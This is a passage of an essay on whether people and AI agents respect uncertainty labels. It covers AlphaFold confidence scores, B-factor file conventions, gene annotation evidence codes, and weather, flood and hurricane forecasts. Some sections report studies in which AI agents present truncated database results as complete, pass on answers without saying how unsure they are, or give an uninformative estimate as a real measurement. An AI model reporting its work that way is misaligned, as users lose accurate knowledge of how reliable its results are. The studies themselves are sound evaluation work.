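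For single proteins, AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, follows accuracy so closely that it is hard to tell whether users are responding to the score or to the quality of the prediction. Some programs also trim low-confidence regions automatically before a crystallographer uses the model, so the score affects the work without the crystallographer having seen it.

Mohnen and Gans don't claim to have solved this. They use coverage to measure how useful a prediction is, and they adjust for other reasons why deposits might have grown, such as a protein's medical importance. The kinds of structure that increased don't answer the question either. The number of further structures that showed a protein in a new shape, or bound to another molecule, roughly doubled. A biologist who understood pLDDT would want these experiments because the score doesn't cover such questions, but so would one who had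 never heard of pLDDT and noticed only that the prediction showed one shape with nothing attached.

Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that structural biologists use AlphaFold selectively, pursuing novel proteins where its confidence scores are high. Their data fit this account, but they would look the same if biologists had tried predictions on all sorts of unfamiliar proteins and succeeded mainly where the predictions were good.

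Hill and Stein use pLDDT as a proxy for accuracy. Their small result doesn't show that experimenters ignored the scores, because some may have dropped well-predicted proteins while others started work on them. An experimenter may also have seen a score of 95 and reasonably gone ahead with the experiment, because some of the highest-scoring residues are misplaced.

Qian's finding is the hardest to explain unless somebody knew the scores. A laboratory that skips an experiment because the prediction is good has to judge the prediction without measurements of its own. pLDDT is the obvious guide, but there are others. Biologists know which kinds of protein AlphaFold handles well, although comparing proteins within narrow classes should remove some of that effect. The worst predictions also often look wrong to an expert. A funder may also have refused to pay for a structure that AlphaFold seemed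 to have solved, in which case the funder may have read the score instead of the biologist.

A better test would check whether biologists' choices jump at the boundaries between the AlphaFold database's colour bands. Residues scoring 89 and 91 are coloured differently although they are about equally accurate, so choices should jump there if biologists go by the colours and change smoothly if they respond only to quality. The comparisons above can't reveal such a jump because they use broad groups of proteins or gradual trends across them.

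Another test would use cases where the label is wrong, such as nearly correct regions that score below 70. Biologists who trust the score would leave these regions out of their starting models, while those who try every prediction would find that these regions work. The test would need many more confirmed examples than there are now.

Counts of AlphaFold's users don't show whether they respect its confidence scores, because people can use a prediction without looking at its scores. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), by staff at Google DeepMind, found about 850 archive entries up to January 2023 from papers that used AlphaFold. According to Sun and colleagues, a fifth of new structures by 2024 came from papers that cited AlphaFold 2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49% more structures than others in the field.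 They matched researchers on their earlier records to make the comparison fairer, but those who took up the tool may still differ in other ways from those who didn't.

### Biologists who don't solve structures

Most people who look at a predicted protein never deposit a structure. They might use the prediction to decide which residue to mutate or to guess which proteins bind to each other. These biologists are probably less familiar with AlphaFold's scores than crystallographers are, and they have fewer chances to find out that a prediction was wrong.

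Hill and Stein also used difference-in-differences, on publications linked to 546,646 proteins. After AlphaFold's release, research on proteins without an experimental structure grew by 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins that already had one. This is good evidence that the predictions were useful. The comparison can't show whether researchers responded to AlphaFold's confidence scores, because the average score (pLDDT) was almost the same in both groups, at 87.5 and 87.8.

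Sun and colleagues found a similar change in 248,191 papers that draw on structural knowledge. By 2025, genes whose proteins had no experimental structure made up about 5 percentage points more of the genes in these papers than a comparison with other gene papers would predict. This comparison also doesn't account for how confident the predictions were.

### The missing audit

The most direct evidence would be a count of how many papers, in a sample of those that use AlphaFold, state a pLDDT, show a PAE plot or leave out low-scoring regions. There appears to be no published count of this kind, although the scores have been public since 2021.

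Australian Structural Biology Computing's *best practices alphafold* recommends that papers include the PAE plot with its colour key, in the main text or the supplement. It also recommends reporting pTM, a score for the predicted structure as a whole, and ipTM where there is more than one chain. Nobody seems to have counted how many authors follow these guidelines.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that 218,000 articles incorporate elements of AlphaFold 2 into their methods. An audit of 400 of them, chosen at random, would be enough to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, what share report a confidence score. For a larger sample, an auditor could use a language model to sort the papers and check its answers against papers classified by hand. Sun and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that draw on structural knowledge.

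Finding the papers would be harder. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson trace AlphaFold's influence through citations, which leaves out anyone who uses a prediction without citing it. Hill and Stein found that only about 2% of protein papers in 2024 cited one of the three main AlphaFold papers, and they suspect that many users don't cite them. Researchers who leave out the citation may well leave out the confidence scores too, so a sample drawn from citations would probably make reporting the scores look more common than it is.

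Simply counting the papers that omit confidence scores would also treat some harmless omissions as failures, since a paper about a single domain may not need a PAE plot. Because the AlphaFold database is public, an auditor could look up the omitted scores and check whether a paper's conclusions depend on a residue scored below 70 or on an uncertain arrangement of domains. If papers that report no scores rarely relied on such predictions, the researchers had probably checked the scores or had some other way of spotting bad predictions. Frequent reliance would be much stronger evidence that users disregard the labels than anything in the deposit records.

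## Where labels get lost in files, databases and AI agents

Biologists can respect a confidence score only if it reaches them. A predicted structure passes through at least one file, often a database, and increasingly an AI agent that fetches the data, before researchers use it in a paper. Any of these steps can lose the score or pass it on in a form that the next user misreads.

### The B-factor column

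Most programs that handle protein structures can read the PDB format, which dates from the 1970s and gives each atom one line of text. Each line includes the atom's coordinates and its B-factor, which describes how widely the atom's position is spread around its average. A high B-factor means the position is uncertain. The format has no column for a predicted confidence score, so AlphaFold puts its score, pLDDT, in the B-factor column, although a high pLDDT means the predicted position is more certain.

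The mix-up matters in molecular replacement, where crystallographers use a predicted structure as a starting model. The software gives less weight to atoms with high B-factors. If nobody converts the scores, the residues that AlphaFold predicts most confidently get the lowest weight, as Oeffner, Croll and colleagues (2022) explain in *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE*. Their conversion tool belongs to Phenix, one of the two main software packages for crystallography. It turns pLDDT into a typical error Δ, in ångströms, and then turns the error into a B-factor:

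Δ = 1.5 × e^(4 × (0.7 − pLDDT/100))

B = (8π²/3) × Δ²

A residue with a pLDDT of 90 gets an error of 0.7 Å and a B-factor of 12. Without the conversion, the software finds a B-factor of 90, which by the second formula means an error of 1.8 Å. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| pLDDT | Error implied by the raw score | Error implied after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.8 Å | 0.7 Å |
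| 70 | 1.6 Å | 1.5 Å |
| 50 | 1.4 Å | 3.3 Å |
| 30 | 1.1 Å | 7.4 Å |

The raw scores rank the residues in reverse order and make a nearly random stretch look about as good as an excellent one.

Nobody seems to have counted how often crystallographers make this mistake, but some still do. In *pruning & confidence of AlphaFold models for MR*, a thread on a crystallographers' mailing list, Randy Read (2026), who helped write the conversion tool, warned colleagues never to use a model straight out of AlphaFold, because "we keep seeing people making this mistake". Another member of the list suggested giving the score a properly named field in mmCIF, a newer file format introduced about 30 years ago. AlphaFold's mmCIF files already list the scores under their own name, but they also repeat them beside the coordinates under the label "B-factor". Read added that many people prefer the old format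 and that some programs still can't read the new one.

The harm done by the mistake is also uncertain. *Using multiple computer-predicted structures as molecular replacement models* (Korban, Mikhailovskii and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of B-factor in models of one small protein. B-factors based on pLDDT worked about as well as those based on each atom's exposure to the surrounding water, and both worked better than giving every atom the same value. This suggests that discarding the label does some harm, though an older method can replace it. The team didn't test the raw pLDDT scores, which would presumably do worse than equal values because they give more weight to the wrong atoms.

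A crystallographer who forgets the conversion may notice that the calculation fails. But a biologist who colours the protein by B-factor in a general-purpose viewer gets no such warning, and may mistake the most reliable parts for the most flexible.

### Trimming by default

By default, Phenix's tool also deletes every residue with a pLDDT below 70. Oeffner and colleagues explain that low-scoring stretches often have an unrealistic shape that would collide with neighbouring molecules in the crystal. They add that pLDDT describes the central carbon of each residue, so where it is low, the other atoms are probably even further out of place than the score suggests.

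CCP4, the other main package, has a similar import step, according to *AlphaFold two years on*. *Predicted models and CCP4* describes a menu option that runs the same conversion code. Crystallographers who use these tools can therefore respect the label without reading it. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, a fully automated procedure removed the parts of each prediction that scored below 70, converted the remaining scores and split the model into domains. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that molecular replacement then succeeded for 208 of 215 structures, all of which had originally needed a more laborious method.

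The default still depends on the user running the tool and telling it what the column contains. That column might hold pLDDT on a scale of 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, or, if the model comes from the rival program RoseTTAFold, an error in ångströms. Phenix's tool can work out the scale from the numbers. *Phenix Process Predicted Model protocol*, a guide to running the tool inside Scipion, describes a warning that appears if the user says the column holds errors in ångströms when it holds pLDDT.

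PAE is easier to lose because it comes in a separate file. Oeffner and colleagues tried molecular replacement for a human protein of 372 residues. It failed when they used the whole prediction as one rigid piece, but worked after a software tool used the PAE file to split the model into domains. The tool can also look for domains from the shape alone, but it didn't find the right ones with its default settings. A user with only the coordinates would have had to experiment with the settings or divide the model by eye.

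The Phenix manual, *Processing AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold and other predicted models*, gives a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.75 between predicted and actual scores, so a fixed cut-off keeps some wrong stretches and deletes some nearly correct ones, like those Williams and colleagues described.

The processed file no longer contains pLDDT, only B-factors for the remaining residues. This hardly matters to crystallographers, who then check the model against their own data. But a colleague who receives the processed model from them can't tell whether a gap is a stretch that AlphaFold was unsure about or one that nobody included in the prediction.

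### From the file to the figure

Most readers of a paper see a picture of the protein, not the file. Many biologists make these pictures with a program called UCSF ChimeraX. According to its help page, *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*, the program colours a prediction it has just made by pLDDT, but a user who reopens the saved file has to type a command to get the colours back. A biologist who doesn't know the command, or prefers another colour scheme, will publish a figure without the scores.

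The colours can also mislead. In the AlphaFold database's colour bands, a residue with a confidence score of 71 is light blue and one with a score of 69 is yellow. ChimeraX blends its colours gradually, so the same two residues look almost identical. Without a key, readers who know one scheme may misjudge a figure that uses the other.

Voluntary guidelines from Australian Structural Biology Computing ask authors to say in the figure or its legend that a structure is a prediction, and to include at least one picture coloured by pLDDT with its key. AlphaFold normally produces five models of each protein, and the guidelines also recommend sharing the files for all five, along with their PAE data. If the five models disagree, readers have a further reason for doubt that a single picture would hide. Sharing the files also helps anyone who wants to reuse the prediction in a program, since a program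 can't easily recover the pLDDT scores from a coloured picture.

### Evidence codes in biological databases

Some labels give the source of a value instead of the size of its error. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes do, and databases use it to attach terms such as "DNA repair" to genes. Each annotation carries an evidence code. The code IDA means a curator inferred the function from a direct experiment. IEA means a computer assigned it and no curator checked that particular annotation. The great majority of annotations are IEA.

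Biologists often use annotations in bulk. They might take 300 genes that respond to a drug and look for functions that turn up more often than expected by chance. g:Profiler, a popular tool for this, includes IEA annotations unless the user excludes them, so a biologist can finish the analysis without looking at any evidence codes. There seems to be no good count of how many biologists do this.

Ignoring the codes is sometimes reasonable. In *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012) checked computer-assigned (IEA) annotations against later experiments and found them about as reliable as annotations that curators had inferred without experimental evidence. A user who drops every IEA annotation but keeps the curators' inferences therefore loses a lot of data for little gain in accuracy.

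The greater danger is that errors spread. When researchers sequence a new gene, software usually finds the most similar gene in a database and copies its function. That function may itself have been copied, so a mistake can pass through several databases, and each new copy looks like another confirmation. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes and colleagues, 2009) checked 37 well-studied enzyme families in four databases. In Swiss-Prot, where curators review the entries, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three, which relied more on automatic annotation, average error rates ranged from 5 to 63% across the six larger groups that the families belonged to. Most errors were overpredictions, which gave a gene a more specific function than the evidence supported. The study covered only enzymes, and its figures may be out of date because the databases have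 changed a good deal since 2009.

### A case where dropping the label did little harm

In *CAPSUL* (2026), Hu, Lin and colleagues built a collection of 20,181 human proteins for training AI models to predict where in the cell a protein works. They took the structures from the AlphaFold database and kept the low-confidence ones. One of the models they tested, CDConv, learned from the structures and sequences without using the confidence scores.

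To check whether poor structures had hurt the predictions, Hu and colleagues split 3,028 test proteins into three equal groups by average pLDDT. They measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted locations that are right with the share of real locations that the model finds:

| Average pLDDT | F1, all predictions pooled | F1, every location counted equally | F1, nucleus | F1, mitochondria |
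|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6 to 99.4 | 0.443 | 0.233 | 0.462 | 0.593 |
| 70.4 to 83.5 | 0.446 | 0.228 | 0.601 | 0.430 |
| 28.1 to 70.4 | 0.469 | 0.179 | 0.720 | 0.254 |

In the pooled figures, the model did slightly better on the least confident structures. It did use the structures, since the pooled score fell from 0.452 to 0.329 when Hu and colleagues replaced all the coordinates with random ones.

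Hu and colleagues conclude that the collection is robust to low confidence, which is fair for the pooled score but too strong for individual locations. The low-scoring group contained more proteins from the nucleus (476, against 318 in the high-scoring group), and the model was good at recognising these. It was much worse at placing low-scoring proteins in the mitochondria, and the average over all locations also fell. Floppy proteins, which tend to score low, are common in the nucleus, so the model may have learned to use floppiness as a clue. In that case the low-confidence structures helped it recognise nuclear proteins, though they were poor for placing mitochondrial ones. Hu and colleagues didn't train a model without the low-confidence structures, which would have been a more direct test.

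The same collection shows that acting on a label can do more harm than ignoring it. About 14% of its location annotations had no experimental support, according to codes from UniProt, a large protein database. Hu and colleagues compared three methods: counting these annotations in full, giving them 70% of the normal weight, and treating them as false. Their best sequence-based model had pooled F1 scores of 0.495, 0.481 and 0.418 respectively. With the third method, the model stopped predicting that any protein leaves the cell, although it had previously recognised such proteins very well. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the third method also seems to have changed the correct answers in the test set. Even so, treating the annotations as false misinterprets the label, which means only that no experiment has confirmed them.

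### What AI agents receive from databases

An AI agent usually consults a scientific database through a wrapper, a small program that queries the database's programming interface (API) and returns some or all of the answer. The agent doesn't see the website a biologist would see, so it can respect a label shown there only if the API includes the label, the wrapper passes it on and the agent interprets it correctly.

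In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for breaks in this chain in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to hundreds of scientific databases and programs. They focused on calls that appear to succeed but return incomplete or misleading results without alerting the user or the agent. They checked 198 test cases from 15 databases and other resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API, 25 arose in the wrapper, and only a few were misreadings by the agent.

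Many of the 91 have nothing to do with uncertainty, such as a missing search function. But several involve a label that would affect what a scientist does next:

| Database | Label | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AMPSphere (peptides that may kill microbes) | probabilities that a peptide kills microbes or damages red blood cells | the website shows them, but the API leaves them out |
| BV-BRC (genomes of bacteria and viruses) | estimates of a genome's completeness, contamination and overall quality | the API returns them, but the wrapper drops them |
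| ClinVar (gene variants and disease) | which submissions count towards the overall verdict on a variant | the API returns it, but the wrapper drops it |
| ChIP-Atlas (where proteins bind to DNA) | the statistical significance of each binding site | it reaches the agent, which misreads it |

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for ten peptides from AMPSphere to test as antibiotics. A person using the website could check each peptide's predicted probability of damaging blood cells and skip those with a high one. The agent gets the sequences without these probabilities, but its list of ten would look as complete as one chosen with them.

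The ChIP-Atlas score is −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is the expected share of false discoveries among sites at least that significant. A score of 20 means q is 1%, and doubling the score to 40 makes q a hundred times smaller, at 0.01%. In one test, the agent treated a score of 500 as a raw count. It was running on a lightweight version of Google's Gemini 3.5, and a stronger model might apply the formula correctly. But even a stronger model cannot read a field that the wrapper has removed, though it might detect that the field is missing and search elsewhere.

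The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a service being unavailable, but often didn't report silent ones. For example, searches of EMDB, a database of electron microscopy maps with more than 61,000 entries, return at most 1,000 results. An agent that calls a truncated list "the results" presents it as complete.

Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 of the 198 suspected failures they tested (46%), but they warn that this share doesn't represent how often agents' database queries fail in ordinary use. To find the test cases, they had an AI model compare each resource's website, documentation, API and reported bugs, and list places where something might go wrong. They then wrote queries to trigger those problems. They also describe the choice of the 15 resources in two ways, as random in one place and as based on documented suspicions in another. The audit is good evidence that these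 failures exist and of where they arise, but not of how common they are.

AlphaFold was not among the 15, and there appears to be no published test of whether agents use pLDDT when they have it. One could give an agent the same protein twice, with the scores of two regions swapped the second time, and see whether it changes its advice about where to aim a drug. The file format would also matter, because an agent that knows the PDB format but isn't told that the structure is a prediction could mistake pLDDT for the B-factors normally stored in the same column.

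### Confidence laundering

Values can also lose their uncertainty labels when agents pass them to each other without a database. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where one agent makes a shaky decision and passes it on in a neat form that the next agent trusts too much. A well-formed search query or a fluent answer looks equally finished whether the first agent was sure of it or almost chose something else.

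Their example is an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times. The next agent receives identical text in both cases, so it can't tell from the text alone whether the choice was confident or nearly a tie. It may later find that the search results are poor, but it has no reason to be suspicious from the start.

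To measure how much gets lost, Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B, a very small language model, answer questions with the help of a web search. It answered each question 20 times. If the answers mostly agreed in meaning, they classed the model as certain, and if the answers scattered, as uncertain. They then tested how well a second program could tell the two apart from different kinds of handoff. The middle column below gives the chance that the program ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so 50% would be guessing:

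| What the second program received | Correct ranking | Correct classification |
|---|---|---|
| the answer alone | 62% | 70% |
| the answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 67% | 77% |
| the answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 79% | 79% |
| the answer and the first model's internal activity | 87% | 89% |

The ranking figures support the main point that an answer alone reveals little about how unsure the model was. More surprisingly, a numerical score helped little. The problem may be that this score was poor, not that numerical scores are unhelpful in general, because a score based on how widely the 20 answers varied would have identified the uncertain cases almost perfectly.

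The classification figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of the questions were uncertain by one of the paper's definitions. If the classification figures use that definition, a program that called every case uncertain would have done as well as the written description and better than the numerical score.

The experiment also required the second program only to detect uncertainty, not to decide what to do about it. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. Shi and colleagues report that several language models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. That test is closer to the question of whether agents act on labels, but they describe it only briefly.

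### Results that never had a label

An uncertainty label can be missing because the AI agent never produced one. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a team of AI agents that analyses astronomical data and writes up the results. They gave it four research problems, with five attempts at each, and checked whether it reported known weaknesses in its own analysis. It failed to do so on all four.

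One problem used the brightness of exploding stars to study how the universe is expanding. These data alone can't determine the present rate of expansion, because a different rate would fit them equally well if the stars' true brightness were also different. The agent gave a rate anyway. Rawat and Flek say its estimate only reflected the range of values it had allowed at the start, from 50 to 90, and that it presented the result as a real measurement. They criticise it for estimating the rate, which seems unfair because their instructions asked for it, though a careful astronomer would have added a warning.

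An estimate like this can come with a normal-looking error margin. If every value from 50 to 90 is equally likely, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is about 12, so an agent that had learned nothing from the data could report "70 ± 12". A reader would take that for a rough measurement, even if every later paper copied the margin faithfully.

On another problem, the agent made five estimates of the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. They differed by a factor of almost 800, and none was close to the published value. In one attempt the agent mentioned an odd shape in its plots, but it never warned that the mass was unreliable. The spread across the five runs made the problem obvious, but a user who ran the analysis only once would have had no sign of it.

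Rawat and Flek also gave the system 14 simpler computing tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With the right documentation, the system did well on most of them, but on one it usually left out a setting and produced values wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The program ran normally and the output file had the right format. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The study covered only four research problems and one system, so it can't show how often today's agents leave out a warning they should have given.

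## What weather and climate users report, and cases where labels were misread

Many weather forecasts reach the public as a single number with no uncertainty label. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Morss, Demuth and Lazo, 2008) reports a 2006 online survey of how Americans interpret them. Most respondents assumed some uncertainty even though the forecast stated none. Given a forecast high of 75°F, more than two thirds expected a temperature between 73 and 77°F, or a wider range. A clear majority also liked forecasts that stated their uncertainty, and many preferred them to single numbers.

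The same survey tested whether people act on the uncertainty they assume. Morss and colleagues had about half the respondents imagine being fruit growers who would lose $100,000 if the temperature fell below 32°F. Protecting the crop would cost $10,000 for some and $20,000 for others.

| Forecast for tonight | Share who would protect the crop |
|---|---|
| low of 37°F | 22% |
| low of 35°F | 35% |
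| low of 33°F | 72% |
| 40% chance of 32°F or lower | 75% |

Taken literally, a forecast low of 33°F rules out frost, yet 72% would have paid for protection. If such forecasts are typically off by about 2°F, as in the road-salting game, the chance of frost is roughly one in three. So it makes sense that people responded to the forecast much as they did to an explicit 40% chance.

Replacing a forecast of 33°F with "32 to 34" or "31 to 35" changed few decisions, and 70% of the imaginary growers gave the same answer all three times. A stated range adds little when people already assume one of about that width. It should be more useful on days when the forecast is unusually uncertain, because people can't tell that from a single number.

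Respondents were worse at using percentages. The other half of the sample imagined managing a reservoir that would overflow after four inches of rain, with the same costs and losses. Under the cost-loss rule, everyone should have acted once the chance of damage exceeded 10 or 20%, depending on the cost they were given. Across both groups, 85% answered consistently, meaning that if they acted at one probability, they also acted at every higher one. But 23% would not act even at a 40% chance of damage, when the expected loss was $40,000.

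Morss and colleagues left 183 people who refused to act on any forecast out of that figure because they suspected these people had misunderstood the task. With everyone included, about a third would not have acted at 40%. Doubling the cost of protection made almost no difference. No money was at stake and each person saw only one cost, so these answers are weak evidence of what real growers do. But the students in the salting game also waited for too high a probability.

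In *Communicating uncertainty via probabilities*, Handmer and Proudley (2007) drew on public surveys by Australia's weather bureau. Most of the public had a basic grasp of rain probabilities, though significant groups did not. Forecasters themselves showed limited agreement on what these probabilities meant.

### Probabilities that stay inside the weather service

Weather services have run ensembles since the 1990s, but outside users seldom see the resulting probabilities. In *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) name standard airport forecasts and several flood offices as the exceptions. They say forecasters seldom share probabilities because they worry that lay people find them hard to understand and that users don't want them.

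A single official warning can't suit users who act at different probabilities. In Kox and colleagues' 2015 study of German emergency responders, about 30% said they would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50%, and about 35% said they would start at 70%.

Fundel and colleagues describe how the German weather service offered probabilities to three groups of professionals. For emergency managers, it built a website and logged which displays they opened. In the three days around storm Xavier in October 2017, 93 accounts in the storm's path opened displays 439 times. Some looked about a day ahead, before the first official weather watch. For storm Herwart, three weeks later, 114 accounts opened displays 722 times, and interest began to build earlier, perhaps because Xavier had caused so much damage.

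These logs are better evidence than self-reports that people look at a label. But they don't record what the managers understood or decided, and several people usually shared an account. In a survey of 100 users, 27% said they used the probabilities regularly, and 88% wanted to keep receiving them.

Road maintenance crews were harder to persuade. They at first objected to using probabilities for short-term decisions, because they were responsible for preventing accidents and didn't want to rely on "uncertain" information. The weather service therefore began with the decision whether to schedule extra staff for a weekend, which put only money at risk. Planners from across Germany agreed at a workshop that a 10% chance of snow was enough to schedule the extra staff. After a winter of using the forecasts, none of the 20 who answered a follow-up survey had acted at 10%, and their thresholds ranged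 from 20% to 80%.

Fundel and colleagues suggest that the planners had learned from experience. The 10% was also a group's answer to a hypothetical question, and the planners who didn't reply might have answered differently. Either way, the threshold people name in a survey may be far from the one they use. The planners wouldn't put figures on their costs and losses, apparently because in most of their work this would mean putting a price on a life, so an observer can't tell which of the thresholds between 20 and 80% were too high.

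The operators of Germany's electricity grid knew that forecasts of wind and solar power could be badly wrong, and wanted probabilities. But their grid software accepts only a single forecast, and they make too many decisions to be able to convert probabilities by hand.

A survey taken before the project would have found hardly anyone in any of the three groups using probabilities, mostly because nobody had provided them in a usable form. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reports that American flood managers were in a similar position. Their daily forecasts gave a single expected water level for each of the next four days, although the error could be several feet.

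### British planners and climate probabilities

In 2009 the Met Office published UKCP09, a set of climate projections for the UK that gave probabilities for changes in temperature and rainfall in each 25 km square of the country. Samuel Tang and Suraje Dessai studied how people who plan for climate change used the projections. They concluded in 2012 that the probabilities made the science more credible but less relevant to decisions.

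Part of the difficulty was that each square had its own probabilities. A water company with reservoirs in two valleys could look up the chance of a much drier summer in each, but not the chance of both in the same summer. The morning and afternoon rain forecasts had the same problem, but far less was at stake.

The next set, UKCP18, kept the probabilities and added individual model runs in which the weather is physically consistent across locations. The company can now test its reservoirs against a complete simulated drought. But the share of runs that end in a water shortage isn't the probability of a shortage, because 15 of the 28 global runs come from variants of a single Met Office model that warms relatively fast.

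### Grand Forks, 1997

In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks on the opposite bank. Nobody is known to have died there, but the damage came to about $3.6 billion. The forecasts became notorious, and a common account is that the city took a predicted crest of 49 feet as a ceiling. The National Weather Service's timetable of the flood includes these announcements:

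| Date | Predicted crest | River level at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow, 49 feet with a normal amount | not given |
| 6 April, after a blizzard | 49 feet | 35.7 feet |
| 14 April | 50 feet | 43.7 feet |
| 17 April, evening | 51.5 to 52 feet | 50.9 feet |
| 18 April, morning | 53 feet | 52.0 feet |
| 18 April, evening | 54 feet | 52.6 feet |

The river peaked at 54.35 feet. By then the levees had failed, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet.

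*Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's review of the flood, estimates that the river had about a 50% chance of reaching 49 feet, the higher of the two February figures. The river had equalled or passed the higher figure after 6 of 12 such outlooks since 1980. That figure was never meant as a maximum, but many users took the two numbers for the lowest and highest possible crests. When definite forecasts replaced the outlooks in mid-April, some people read those as a limit too. Others allowed for errors of 2 to 10%, or about one to five feet at 49 feet.

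City officials did allow for error, so the common account is too simple. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) reports that they added three feet to the 49-foot forecast and prepared for 52, but this margin was too small. The council puts the error in earlier floods at about 10%, or five feet. If that was typical, and the river was as likely to rise above the forecast as to stay below it, the chance of passing 52 feet was between a quarter and a third, which was a very large risk with most of the city behind the levees.

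Forecasters usually qualified their predictions in words, but they never gave officials a number for the likely error. They also repeated the 49-foot figure for 45 days. They kept that figure in early April, when their model predicted a much lower crest. They kept it again while they gathered data after a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation, though they dropped the condition about normal precipitation. Residents who heard the same number after the blizzard could reasonably conclude that the snow had made no difference.

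The 1979 flood made a forecast of 49 feet seem both precise and harmless. The forecast that year had also been 49 feet, the river had peaked at 48.8, and the city had survived. Forecasters meant the new forecast, slightly above the old record, to alarm people, but it reassured them.

The forecasters could have supplied a probability by counting how often the river had passed earlier outlooks. This needed no new model, and it would have shown the city that the river had an even chance of passing 49 feet. Their own method couldn't show the effect of a wet spring, because it used only two scenarios for future precipitation, none and normal. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* notes that the agency was testing ensemble forecasts that spring on the Des Moines River, but not on the Red River. Even an ensemble of possible weather would have missed a large part of the error,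 which came from converting the predicted flow past the town into a river height. Forecasters do this with a curve based on past measurements. At Grand Forks the curve stopped near the 1979 record, and their extension of it gave heights that were too low.

Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, blames both sides: forecasters explained the uncertainty badly, officials misunderstood it, and neither thought enough about the worst case. That seems fair, although the forecasters' failure was larger, because the officials couldn't have worked out the odds from what they received. The officials had also asked for a single number. Some people did plan beyond the forecast. On 16 April, with the predicted crest at 50 feet, the US Army Corps of Engineers alerted its crews to raise the levees to 54 feet, which they had two days to do.

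One warning without figures seems to have worked well. At a press conference in Washington in March, the weather service warned of "more water than you've ever seen before". The National Research Council reports that sales of flood insurance to households then rose dramatically.

After the 1997 flood, the weather service's reviewers asked users what they wanted instead. Some wanted a full set of probabilities, and others wanted a single best estimate. Some wanted a range only if it was narrow, and some said they would use only the top of it. The service chose probabilities. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported that in March 2009 the service gave a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo. The 49-foot forecast in 1997 was the same kind of middle estimate, but the public wasn't told so then.

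### Hurricane Charley, 2004

Before Hurricane Charley in 2004, Florida's residents received an uncertainty label, the cone on the National Hurricane Center's map. The map also had a thin black line down the middle of the cone to show the most likely track. From early on 12 August until late the next morning, the line ran to Tampa Bay. Then Charley turned slightly east. At about 3:45 pm on 13 August it struck the coast near Punta Gorda, about 70 miles south of Tampa, with winds of about 150 mph. The storm directly killed ten people and caused about $14 billion in damage.

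The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2006) reports that the area Hurricane Charley hit had been inside the forecast cone for almost four days, under a hurricane watch for almost 35 hours and under a warning for almost 23. Betty Morrow, a social scientist on the assessment team, interviewed about 100 people in Fort Myers and Punta Gorda. Over 90% told her that, until it was too late to act, they had heard the hurricane would hit Tampa and not them.

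*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) also reports figures from a larger survey by several federal agencies. In every area studied, 57 to 68% of people called the forecast map "very important" to their decision whether to evacuate. In the zones most exposed to flooding, 53% of residents around Tampa Bay left, compared with 31% on the southwest coast, where Hurricane Charley came ashore. About half of those who stayed there said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading directly for them.

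Broad and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the map, since evacuation orders, housing, pets and past hurricanes also matter. Tampa was the most likely target for most of the time, so somewhat more people should have left there, and the gap between the two areas doesn't prove that people misread the map. Morrow's interviews also took place about two weeks after the disaster, in the places it had damaged, where people had good reason to remember the forecast as wrong.

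The answers about a direct hit are more informative. On the morning of landfall, the official chance that Charley would strike the Charlotte Harbor area, which includes Punta Gorda, was 50%, according to the hurricane center's director. Few people with a house on an exposed shore would knowingly wait for a higher probability before acting. But the cone map didn't show this number. It showed a line that went away from Punta Gorda and a white area that covered much of the state. The hurricane center's website didn't explain in detail how it drew the cone.

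Many people never saw the official map, because television stations drew their own versions. One Miami station removed the line so that viewers would look at the whole cone, while another kept it. Bryan Norcross, a meteorologist at the station that removed it, thought that broadcasters on the west coast had often wrongly told viewers to watch the line. Broad and colleagues also examined 101 articles in Florida newspapers from 2004 and 2005. In 38% of them, journalists called the graphic the "cone of probability", a name the hurricane center did not use. In about a third, they tried to explain the line, but most of the explanations would not have helped readers.

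The media altered the label the producer sent, and some residents misread the altered version. The hurricane center then asked the public to choose between the old map and two new designs. Of the 962 people who responded, 56% wanted to keep the old map and 13% chose the design that only removed the line. One person objected that without the line, they had mentally connected the dots themselves.

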